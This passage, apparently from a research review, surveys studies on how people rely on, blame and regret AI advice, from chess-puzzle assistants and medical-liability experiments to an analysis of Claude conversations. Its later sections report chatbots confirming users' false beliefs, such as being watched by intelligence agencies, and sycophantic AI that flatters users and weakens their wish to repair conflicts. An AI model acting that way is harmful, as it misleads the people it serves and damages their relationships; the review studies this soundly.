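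Chong and colleagues also found that players often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes, and so kept relying on a poor AI. A player who accepts a bad suggestion and learns that the move was poor concludes that they are bad at chess puzzles and loses self-confidence. On the next puzzle, they doubt their own move and accept the AI's again. If the AI is in its bad phase, this move will probably fail too, and their self-confidence drops further. Players could break this cycle by playing their own move and seeing it succeed, but each failure makes them less likely to try.

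The feedback probably made this worse. The experiment's data paper, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), reports that players received feedback on their final move. Someone who gave up a good move for the AI's bad one would see the bad move fail but would not learn that their original move was good.

The cycle can lead the traveller to think the chatbot is more accurate than she is when the opposite is true. Suppose each has been right about fares 6 times out of 10. She then follows five bad tips in a row, each time against her own correct judgement. If she counts the errors against the chatbot, its record falls to 6 out of 15, or 40%, and hers stays at 60%. If she counts them against herself, she puts her own accuracy at 40% and the chatbot's at 60%, so she has more reason than before to follow its next tip.

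Self-blame does not always lead people to rely on AI more. The traveller will use the chatbot less if she thinks "I shouldn't have listened" and more if she thinks "I'm hopeless with fares". Either thought can come with regret. Woolley and Sah's participants felt more to blame after following a poor suggestion than after choosing alone, but we can't tell from this which lesson they drew.

The published chess data include confidence ratings but apparently no blame ratings, so the researchers seem to have inferred self-blame from falling self-confidence. Players also chose when to accept a suggestion. Weaker players may have lost more confidence and accepted more suggestions simply because they were weaker, and even a mediocre AI could be worth following for them.

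Other evidence suggests that people hand over decisions when they doubt themselves. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), 149 people did a logic task, estimated how many errors they had made and chose whether to delegate a decision. The odds of delegating rose by about 50% with each extra error they thought they had made. It made no clear difference whether they would be delegating to a person or a machine. People who thought they had made more errors generally had, so their doubts were partly justified. Self-doubt leads to over-reliance only if it is exaggerated or the AI is worse than the user.

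People may blame themselves more for a mistake when they work with an AI than with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine assessing bank loans with either an AI or a human teammate. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story showed who had caused it. In one of the four studies, with 302 people, participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. In two later studies the gap was about ten points. The researchers think this happens because people see an AI as having less freedom to act, so they assign more of the responsibility to the human.

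This seems to contradict Beretta and colleagues' finding that participants felt less responsible for a bad phone purchase when an algorithm had suggested it than when a shop clerk had. But those participants knew where the bad suggestion came from, while the loan officers did not know who had made the mistake. People may blame the AI when they can trace the mistake to it and otherwise blame themselves. Neither study measured whether people went on to rely on the AI more.

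*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports the opposite effect in an experiment on prediction tasks. When people trusted an AI and it did worse than they would have done, their trust fell on the next task and their predictions got worse. The analysis was exploratory, but the result matches the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which trust fell most after people had switched to a wrong answer. People have less reason to blame themselves for the AI's error when they can compare both their own answer and the AI's with the correct one.

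### Using an AI that has become worse

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested what happens when an AI's advice gets worse and then recovers. In four experiments with 131 people in total, participants classified 216 images, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time, before returning to 90%.

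The paper gives conflicting accounts of how trust changed after the advice got worse. The abstract says that trust rose and distrust fell. The results, discussion and conclusion say that trust fell, distrust rose, and neither returned to its starting level. The regression table doesn't settle the matter, because its figures, read with the weights given in the paper, point to a rise in trust.

If trust did rise, self-blame could be the reason. Participants would have disagreed with the AI more often as its advice got worse, and those who were unsure of what they saw may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. This explanation is speculative, and a fall in trust fits better with most other research on AI errors, so the experiment is weak evidence that people trust an AI more as it gets worse.

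The results on behaviour are clearer. Peters and Scharlau scored how well participants could tell the two kinds of image apart, where 0 meant guessing. Participants averaged 0.95 without advice. With advice, they averaged about 2.0 at first, between 1.3 and 1.4 when the AI got worse, and about 2.0 again when it recovered. So they went back to using the advice, which was sensible because it was again right 90% of the time. If their trust had really fallen and stayed low, they were using advice from an AI they trusted less than before.

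Participants also followed a good deal of wrong advice. When the AI disagreed with their own initial answer, they switched to its answer about 74% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, which would limit the cycle of self-blame. Telling half of them beforehand to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice did not improve their overall performance.

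### Blame for overruling an AI

Even users who know that an AI is often wrong may follow it if they expect others to punish them for overruling it. Suppose the traveller books flights for her company, and her manager can see what the chatbot advised. If it tells her to wait, but she buys and the fare falls, she will have to explain why she ignored it. She may then follow its next tip even though she trusts it no more than before.

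In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with a story about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. About 1,350 US adults, acting as potential jurors, rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

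In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. The table compares doctors who gave the same treatment, with and without the AI's support.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
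| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, US adults rated a doctor 1.22 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave. By 2023 the penalty had fallen to 0.42 points. German adults penalised doctors by 0.30 points for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice, and hardly at all for giving the unusual dose against its advice. The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI advised the standard dose, the physicians rated a doctor who accepted the advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31.

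These penalties matter most when the AI recommends standard care, because a doctor who rejects that advice goes against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, all three groups in the later study judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. A doctor who sticks to standard care therefore risks little by overruling an AI that recommends something else.

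The penalty was larger in an experiment about radiologists, who interpret medical scans. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

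2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants treated the first two cases alike. Agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, but disagreeing with it made the radiologist worse off. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption of an extra penalty for overruling advice better than Albright's view that following advice reduces the penalty for a mistake. It does not settle the question for Kentucky judges, who answer to different people.

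Part of the penalty may be reasonable. If an AI found the bleeding, it must have been possible to see, so jurors have more reason to think the radiologist was careless. But jurors may overestimate how reliable the AI is. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI missed abnormalities. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right.

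How a radiologist uses AI also affects whether people side with the patient after a missed diagnosis. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had interpreted it once without the AI and again with it. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or just for checking twice.

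Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests. In the first radiology experiment, the AI's flag made jurors about a third more likely to side against a radiologist who missed a bleed. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid losing in court should therefore order more tests on flagged scans, including some they think are clean.

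Radiologists sometimes follow wrong AI results. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study on finding lung cancer in chest X-rays, they missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when an AI wrongly reported no abnormality. The researchers attribute this to the influence of apparent authority. Fear of blame is a less likely explanation, because a doctor who expected jurors to react like Bernstein's would gain little from missing a cancer that the AI had also missed.

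### Using the adviser as an excuse

Following advice can also give people an excuse, but an AI seems to be a worse excuse than a person. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. Either a human marketing expert or an AI recommended a figure, which managers could adjust. The researchers used a forecasting method that suited the data badly, and managers saw the adviser's past forecasts beside the actual sales.

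Managers earned more for accurate forecasts and had to write a justification if a forecast was off by more than 10%. Some could blame their adviser, meaning they did not have to justify a forecast if they left the adviser's figure unchanged. The table shows how far managers moved from the bad recommendation and how large their final errors were.

| Adviser | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
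|---|---|---|
| Human, no excuse available | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, excuse available | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, no excuse available | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, excuse available | 5.99% | 16.97% |

When managers had an excuse available, they corrected the human's bad forecast about half as much as they did without one, but they corrected the AI's at least as much. They did not trust the human more or think the human more competent. They felt less responsible when they could blame the adviser, whether human or AI. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expected their bosses to accept a human scapegoat more readily than an AI. When an excuse was available, managers who found the AI easier to interact with adjusted its forecast less than other managers did (4.48% against 6.85%).

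The managers may just have wanted to avoid writing the justification. Aschauer and colleagues reply that the managers would then have treated the human and the AI alike, but the difference in how they treated the two could be chance (p = 0.059). The researchers also dropped 82 of the original 225 managers for failing comprehension questions, which left 87 who had no excuse available and only 56 who had one. If the questions removed more managers from the second group, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

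*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) likewise found that people saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithms, and that this affected their preference for a human. But Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Stout and others in which people who expected to have to justify their travel arrangements preferred to leave them to a software agent rather than decide for themselves.

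### When each kind of blame matters

Self-blame probably matters most when users are unsure of their own ability and can't easily tell who made the mistake. A beginner who gets a wrong spreadsheet total from a chatbot may assume that they described the problem badly, while an accountant is more likely to find the faulty formula. Clear feedback should weaken the cycle, since it reduced reliance on a consistently wrong assistant in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

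Fear of blame from others should matter most when somebody reviews the decision, can see what the AI advised and learns how things turned out. Skill protects users less in this situation, because an expert who is fairly sure that the AI is wrong still risks more blame by overruling it than by following it. Better information about the AI's accuracy would not help much unless the people who might blame the user have it too.

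Asking users whether they or the AI is more likely to be right would help to distinguish those caught in the cycle of self-blame from those who fear blame. The first group will rate themselves too low, while the second may answer accurately and follow the AI anyway.

Neither explanation has been fully tested. The chess experiment recorded reliance over time but apparently not blame. The juror experiments measured blame but didn't examine what doctors do next. No study here followed people who overruled an AI, were criticized for it and then had to decide whether to overrule it again.

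## What can users learn about advice they chose to ignore?

Users who ignore an AI's advice often never find out whether it was right, whereas those who follow bad advice usually see the harm it did. Users can therefore regret following advice more often than ignoring it, even if both regrets would be equally painful. They can also keep a wrong opinion of the AI for a long time.

### Mistakes that go unnoticed

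Users can't always make the comparison that regret depends on. When the traveller follows the chatbot's advice to wait and the fare rises, she knows what she lost because she remembers the first price. If she buys at $300 against its advice and the fare falls to $240, she will find out only if she checks again, which she has little reason to do once she has a ticket.

Suppose a user disagrees with an AI 100 times and follows it half the time, and the AI is right 70% of the time. The user makes 15 mistakes by following it and 35 by ignoring it. If she discovers all 15 but only one in five of the 35, she has 15 reasons to regret following the AI and seven to regret ignoring it. She could easily decide that following it is riskier, although ignoring it leads to more mistakes.

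Users can sometimes find out how advice they ignored would have turned out. If the chatbot tells the traveller to buy at once and she waits, she will see the new fare when she comes back to buy.

### A bad start that lasts

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, but a new user treats it as if it had already been right twice and wrong twice, so she estimates its accuracy at 50%. She follows its first two recommendations and both fail, which happens to about one new user in eleven. She now counts two right out of six, and her estimate drops to 33%. This is a reasonable response to such a short record.

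She then stops following the AI, which makes ten more recommendations, seven of them right. The table shows how her estimate afterward depends on what she learns about them.

| What the user learns about the ten recommendations she ignored | Record in her mind | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 right out of 6 | 0.33 |
| Whether each one was right | 9 right out of 16 | 0.56 |
| Nothing, but she assumes they were all wrong because her own choices seemed to turn out fine | 2 right out of 16 | 0.13 |

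A user who overestimates the AI's accuracy tends to correct her estimate, because she keeps following the advice and sees how it turns out. If the AI were right only 30% of the time but its first two recommendations succeeded, she would estimate its accuracy at 67% and keep following it. After ten more recommendations, three of them right, her estimate would fall to 44%.

Across many users, giving up on an AI after bad advice produces too much distrust, because users who give up wrongly never discover their mistake. Suppose each user follows the AI until its wrong recommendations outnumber its right ones by two, and then gives up for good. If the AI is right 70% of the time, about 18% of users will give up at some point (0.3/0.7, squared). If it is right 30% of the time, all of them will eventually give up, as they should.

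People who avoid whatever hurt them never find out whether it has become safe, a pattern Denrell and March described in 2001 and called the hot stove effect. It can occur even if users don't abandon an AI completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows mathematically that most people who update their beliefs rationally will underestimate something if they gather less information about it when they think poorly of it. A product's public reputation can suffer in the same way, since people who avoid a badly reviewed product don't write new reviews of it.

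An experiment on trust between people, published in *Psychological Science*, directly tested the effect of unequal feedback. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Those who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted. A fare prediction can't choose to cheat as a stranger can, but users who ignore one can similarly miss the evidence of whether it was right.

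### When only action reveals the answer

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy on one patient after another. A machine advises her, but she doesn't know whether it is better or worse than she is. She combines its recommendation with her own opinion and performs the biopsy if the risk of disease seems high enough. She learns whether the patient was ill, and so revises her opinion of the machine, only if she performs the biopsy.

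A doctor who trusts an AI to decide which patients need a test will test only the patients it flags. She learns which of its alarms were false, but not whether it was right to clear the others. If she distrusts the AI, she follows her own opinion and tests some patients it had cleared, so she can find out whether it was right about them. Ignoring the advice can therefore teach her more than following it.

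Suppose a good machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a poor machine flags 70% and 30%. A doctor has the good machine but doesn't know it, and one in ten of her patients is ill. If she tests only the patients it flags, she will find nine illnesses and nine false alarms among every 100 patients she sees. Each confirmed illness is slight evidence for the good machine (90% against 70%), but each false alarm is three times as likely from the poor one. She will become convinced that she has the poor machine, because she never counts the 81 healthy patients it correctly cleared.

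Once she distrusts the machine, she starts testing patients on her own judgement, sees that the machine was usually right about those it had cleared, and begins to trust it again. Then more false alarms make her lose trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can go on forever when illness is rare, so the doctor never settles on an opinion and keeps overruling a machine that is better than she is. When illness is common enough, she learns how accurate the machine is. With the figures above, the threshold is about one ill patient in three.

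Missing feedback can cause over-reliance as well as under-reliance. If illness is very common, most of a worse machine's alarms are correct, and a doctor who trusts it keeps seeing it succeed. Depending on luck, she becomes certain either that it is the worse machine or, wrongly, that it is the better one.

These results describe an idealised doctor, and a more observant one could do better. The good machine flags 18 patients in every 100 and the poor one would flag 34, so she could tell them apart by counting alarms, without any biopsies. De Véricourt and Gurkan rule this out by assuming that the doctor updates her opinion of the machine only after acting.

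Their model still offers a different explanation for some apparent algorithm aversion. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, de Véricourt argues that people who overrule algorithms may not be learning how to use them. Missing feedback can't explain the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, though, because their participants saw the true answer beside every forecast.

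### Choosing not to look

People sometimes avoid information about what they missed even when it is free. Reb and Connolly (2009), in *Myopic Regret Avoidance*, argue that this can spare them some regret now, but that they learn less and so make worse choices later.

In their first experiment, 58 business students chose 20 times among the same three options, each of which paid or cost a random amount. The best option gained 20 cents on average and the worst lost 20 cents. After each choice, students could see what the other two options would have paid. The researchers warned roughly half of them that looking might reveal a better option, "leading to regret", and asked them to rate their regret after every round.

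The warned students declined to look 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the others. The warned students picked the best option more often than the others in the first ten rounds (51% against 43%), but less often in the last ten (63% against 73%).

The effect on feedback is less certain than it seems, because the researchers' statistical tests treated each choice as independent, although every student made 20 of them. If we count students instead of choices, 61% of the warned students always looked at the feedback, compared with 73% of the others, and that gap could easily be chance. Even the warned students looked more than 80% of the time, but they only had to click a button, whereas the traveller would have to go back and search for the fare.

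Another of the experiments suggests that fear of regret can also make people look more. Before playing, 77 students unscrambled sentences. Some students' sentences had words about painful results, such as "loss" and "compared", while others' had words about bad decisions, such as "mistake" and "blame self". Students primed to think about painful results declined to look 27.1% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those primed to think about bad decisions. In the second half of the game, the students who looked more also picked the best option more often (47% against 41%).

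Reb and Connolly explain this by distinguishing regret over a result from regret over a careless decision. People who worry about being careless have a reason to gather the facts, since they could later blame themselves for not looking. When the researchers told another 104 students the range of possible payoffs in advance, so they had nothing to learn by looking, the pattern reversed, and those primed to think about bad decisions more often declined to look (28.4% against 17.2%).

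These experiments did not include an adviser, so applying them to AI is an inference. If the results carry over, a traveller who ignored a chatbot's advice and dreads seeing a cheaper fare will avoid finding out whether the chatbot was right, while one who wants to be a careful buyer will check.

### Confidence without evidence

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied how people's confidence changed when they used or declined AI advice and got no feedback on their work. They asked 200 people to write plans for four events, such as a camping trip, and offered them advice from a chatbot. People requested it for 81% of the events. After writing a plan, those who requested the advice became more confident in the AI, and those who declined it became more confident in themselves. People who requested the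 advice but didn't use it also became more confident in themselves.

It isn't clear that the people who declined the advice were right to be this confident. A language model compared the plans with a reference answer and found 27% of the reference steps in their plans, against 55% in the others. But they were twice as likely to include an important step that the researchers had secretly removed from the AI's advice (30% against 15%). The experiment gave them no way to learn that they had missed good suggestions or that some of them had avoided a gap in the advice.

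Declining the advice may not have caused the rise in self-confidence, because people who declined were already more confident in their own planning. In a second experiment, researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Finishing a task without criticism may be enough to make people more confident in their own ability, whether or not they had help.

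Users who get no feedback can also keep trusting an assistant too much. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants never learned the correct answers, so unlike the user in the worked example, they did not find out that the advice they had followed was wrong. The assistant argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, then disagreed with participants about a question they were unsure of. They accepted its answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an assistant that had been right all four times.

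### Does full feedback solve the problem?

People can learn a good deal about an AI when they see the correct answer after every recommendation. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly said which colour of moving dots was most numerous. There were equal numbers of each colour, so people could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. After every judgement, they were told whether the AI was right, even if they had rejected its answer.

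The AI was right half the time in every version of the experiment, but its confidence meant different things across versions. The table shows how often people judged it correctly.

| The AI's confidence | First ten judgements | Last ten judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Higher when right, on a normal scale | 62% | 86% |
| Higher when right, but generally too high | 55% | 87% |
| Higher when right, but generally too low | 62% | 88% |
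| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. But 44% of those whose AI was more confident when wrong did not learn to use its confidence, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. According to Li and Steyvers's learning model, those who did not learn barely changed how they interpreted the AI's confidence after it made a mistake. Complete feedback is therefore not enough for people who hold on to a wrong idea of what the AI's signals mean.

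The participants also had no answer of their own to defend. Six studies of corporate credit ratings suggest that people who have one may learn more slowly. *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies) reports that over 30 rounds, people made first estimates closer to the AI's and became more accurate when they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. Their final answers still leaned towards their own first estimates.

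In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten had given participants feedback on outcomes. In those ten, the human and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). In the studies without feedback, they tended to do slightly worse (by 0.17). This is weak evidence that feedback helps, because none of the studies varied only the feedback.

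Full feedback also gives people more to regret. The user in the worked example raises her estimate from 0.33 to 0.56 after learning how the ten recommendations she ignored turned out, but she also learns that she was wrong to ignore seven of them.

This extra regret can improve her decisions. Under the rule for two options, she follows the AI when its chance of being right is above (1 + F)/(2 + F + G), where F is the regret she expects from a mistake made by following it and G from a mistake made by ignoring it. Suppose she would feel regret of 0.5 over either mistake if she knew about it, but would discover only one in five of the mistakes she made by ignoring the AI. G then falls to 0.1, and her threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.58. She will reject some advice that is probably right, because she is unlikely to find out if rejecting it was a mistake. Full feedback brings the threshold back to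 0.5.

Full feedback makes decisions worse for a user who dreads only the mistakes she makes by overruling the AI, because expecting to discover them pushes her further towards over-reliance. If F is 0 and G is 0.5, her threshold for following the AI is 0.48 when she would discover one in five of those mistakes, and 0.40 when she would discover them all.

People seem to consider what they will later find out about the outcomes when they make a choice. Reb and Connolly cite a study by Larrick and Boles in which negotiators were more likely to reach a deal when doing so meant they would never learn what their best alternative would have brought. In other experiments they cite, people chose a safe option more often when they would learn how a risky one turned out only if they chose it.

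Regret over ignored advice is useful only if the user can apply what she learns. If the traveller sees that the fare fell after she ignored the chatbot, she can give its advice more weight on her next trip. Someone who asked about a decision they will make only once may feel the regret but learn little they can use.

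## What do people regret after acting on a chatbot's personal advice?

The clearest examples are people who sent a partner or relative a message a chatbot had written, then felt the message was not really theirs. The one large study of real conversations found few such cases, but it could only count people who complained to the chatbot in the same conversation. Most people who acted on false beliefs the chatbot had confirmed expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs.

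Regret over personal advice is harder to study than regret over a plane ticket. A traveller can compare a $380 fare with a $300 one, but someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice never sees how the relationship would have gone. Their regret depends on what they imagine would have happened and on whether the decision still feels like their own.

### Messages that did not feel like their own

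In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values.

To protect users' privacy, language models analyzed the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as plain coding help. A larger model rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a risk was at least moderate, it also checked whether the harm had happened. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's risk ratings were within one level of a person's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "mild" rating counts as agreeing with a "moderate"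 one.

The researchers instructed the model to record a harmful action only if the user said they had done something specific because of the chatbot, and either expressed regret or resentment or recognised that the action did not reflect their own judgement or values. For example, saying that an email written by the chatbot had backfired would count, but mentioning a terrible decision without connecting it to the chatbot would not.

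The model found such cases in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). In one group of about 50, users had sent romantic interests, former partners and family members messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, and some were rejected or blocked, or ended up in a worse argument. The model's summary gives "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition" as typical complaints, though these are illustrations, not exact quotations.

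These users regretted more than a bad result. If the traveller waits to book and the fare rises, she loses money, but she doesn't feel that somebody else made the booking. A person who sends a chatbot's words to a partner may feel that they misrepresented themselves, even if the partner replies kindly. Their complaint that they had ignored their intuition also fits Woolley and Sah's lottery experiments, in which people felt more to blame after following a poor suggestion against their own judgement.

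The rule leaves out a lot of ordinary regret. It excludes people who weighed the chatbot's advice, decided for themselves and had a bad result, and people who followed technical advice that was wrong. The traveller would probably not count, even if she came back to complain about the $80. The rule does include people who regret relying on the chatbot at all, such as those who keep returning to it against their own wishes.

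### Why the true rate is probably higher

Sharma and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound because the model could detect regret only if the user typed it into the same conversation. It would miss someone who regretted a message days after sending it and told only a friend. The data could also be missing the users who lost the most trust, because they may be the least likely to return to the chatbot. The researchers did not follow users across conversations, so they could not tell whether those who expressed regret went on to use Claude less.

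Mistakes by the model could instead make the estimate too high. The researchers describe 13,172 conversations with at least a moderate risk of users handing over decisions that involved their values. If there were no other such conversations, wrongly recording regret in 1% of them would account for nearly half of the 270 cases. Rates may also differ for other chatbots, because they behave differently and attract different users.

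The rate would be higher if it counted only conversations in which people acted on personal advice, but nobody knows how many there were. About 40% of conversations were about software development, where the risks were rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe level of at least one of the three risks.

Polls suggest that many more people have had a bad experience at some point. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports a July 2026 Opinium poll of 837 UK adults who had asked AI for advice. Of these, 23% said that a chatbot's wrong advice had caused them a real problem, and another 13% were not sure. Those who reported a problem described it as embarrassment or upset (30%), a financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) or a damaged relationship (21%).

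NerdWallet's *Using AI for personal finances* reports that 29% of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's money advice said it had hurt their finances, while 39% said it had helped. Fortune's *80% of millennials and Gen Z who used AI for financial advice* (2025) reports more favourable results from an Intuit Credit Karma survey, in which 80% of those who followed the advice said it had helped, although over half of users had also made a bad decision. The same person can be in both groups, since advice can help overall and still lead to a bad decision.

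The gap between 0.018% and 23% is smaller than it looks, because 0.018% is a share of conversations and 23% is a share of people. If every conversation had a 0.018% chance of ending in regret, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have about a one in six chance of regretting at least one. The polls also asked about harm rather than regret, and they relied on people's memories. All three polls were published or commissioned by price-comparison and personal-finance companies, which have an interest in where people go for advice.

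### When the error goes unnoticed

Sharma and colleagues found evidence in about 720 conversations (0.048%) that the chatbot had led users to adopt or strengthen a false belief. In one group of about 50, some users came to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them or that dead people were alive and stalking them. They acted on these beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages and preparing public announcements. Some lost money or got into legal trouble, but most said they still held their beliefs and did not express regret.

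The contrast with the people who sent messages comes partly from the definitions. A case counted as a harmful action only if there was some sign that the user had disowned it, so the model could not record users who acted against their values without noticing. A false belief needed no such sign, and a user who said they were now convinced could be counted. The two rates therefore don't show how often people fail to regret a mistake.

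The cases show how someone can make a mistake without regretting it. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a man that his colleagues are plotting against him, and he accuses them in a meeting. They start to avoid him, which he takes as proof of the plot. He has suffered a loss, but he doesn't think staying quiet would have been better, so he has no reason to regret speaking up. He may trust the chatbot more than before because it seems to have been right.

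Regret can correct trust only if the user notices the error. People who ignore good advice often never see how it would have turned out. The man in the meeting sees the result of following bad advice but misreads it, so showing him more results might not help.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, about 80% of them positively. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk were rated positively more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. So were conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had disowned an action were rated positively much less often, which is unsurprising because the rule for identifying them selects unhappy users.

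These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The ratings still matter because AI companies use human preferences to train chatbots, and training directly on these ratings would reward some conversations that misled people. In a test on 360 invented prompts, however, one of Anthropic's scoring models neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged replies that took over the user's judgement.

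Randomised experiments also show that people can like advice that may harm them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between people who then discussed them with a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Compared with participants who used a less agreeable AI, those who used a sycophantic one were 28% less willing to repair the conflict after an imagined chat and 10% less willing after a live one. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. Someone who never apologises to a friend after such a conversation could lose the friend without blaming the chatbot.

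How this happens is less clear. Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery may narrow people's attention to their own side of the conflict. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with an AI, and those who talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one.

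Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Compared with participants who discussed personal matters with a neutral AI, those who used a sycophantic AI found it more helpful, intended more strongly to act on its advice, and were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In another study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

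### Do people act on the advice, and does it help?

Many people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of even those with the most severe problems.

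In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the high figure partly reflects how readily people report doing what a chatbot suggested. These are all self-reports, and nobody checked what participants had done.

People who followed the advice tended to have better well-being, but this was equally true of people who had talked about hobbies. On average, discussing a problem made people feel slightly worse than discussing hobbies did, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers asked whether the advice had made people feel better, but not whether they regretted taking it. They also filtered out replies that a program judged harmful, which would otherwise have reached about 1% of participants. This removed some of the advice people would have been most likely to regret.

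The most direct measure of regret comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. Over five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, knew their answers to a survey, or had no personal information. Afterwards they rated how much they regretted sharing information and the decisions they made during the study. Neither kind of personal information made a clear difference to these ratings. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the advice itself caused regret, and five days is a short time for a decision about a relationship to go wrong. Participants in all three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and became more willing to take its advice.

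Greater trust doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. People's accounts of what they did after talking to a chatbot may therefore overstate its influence.

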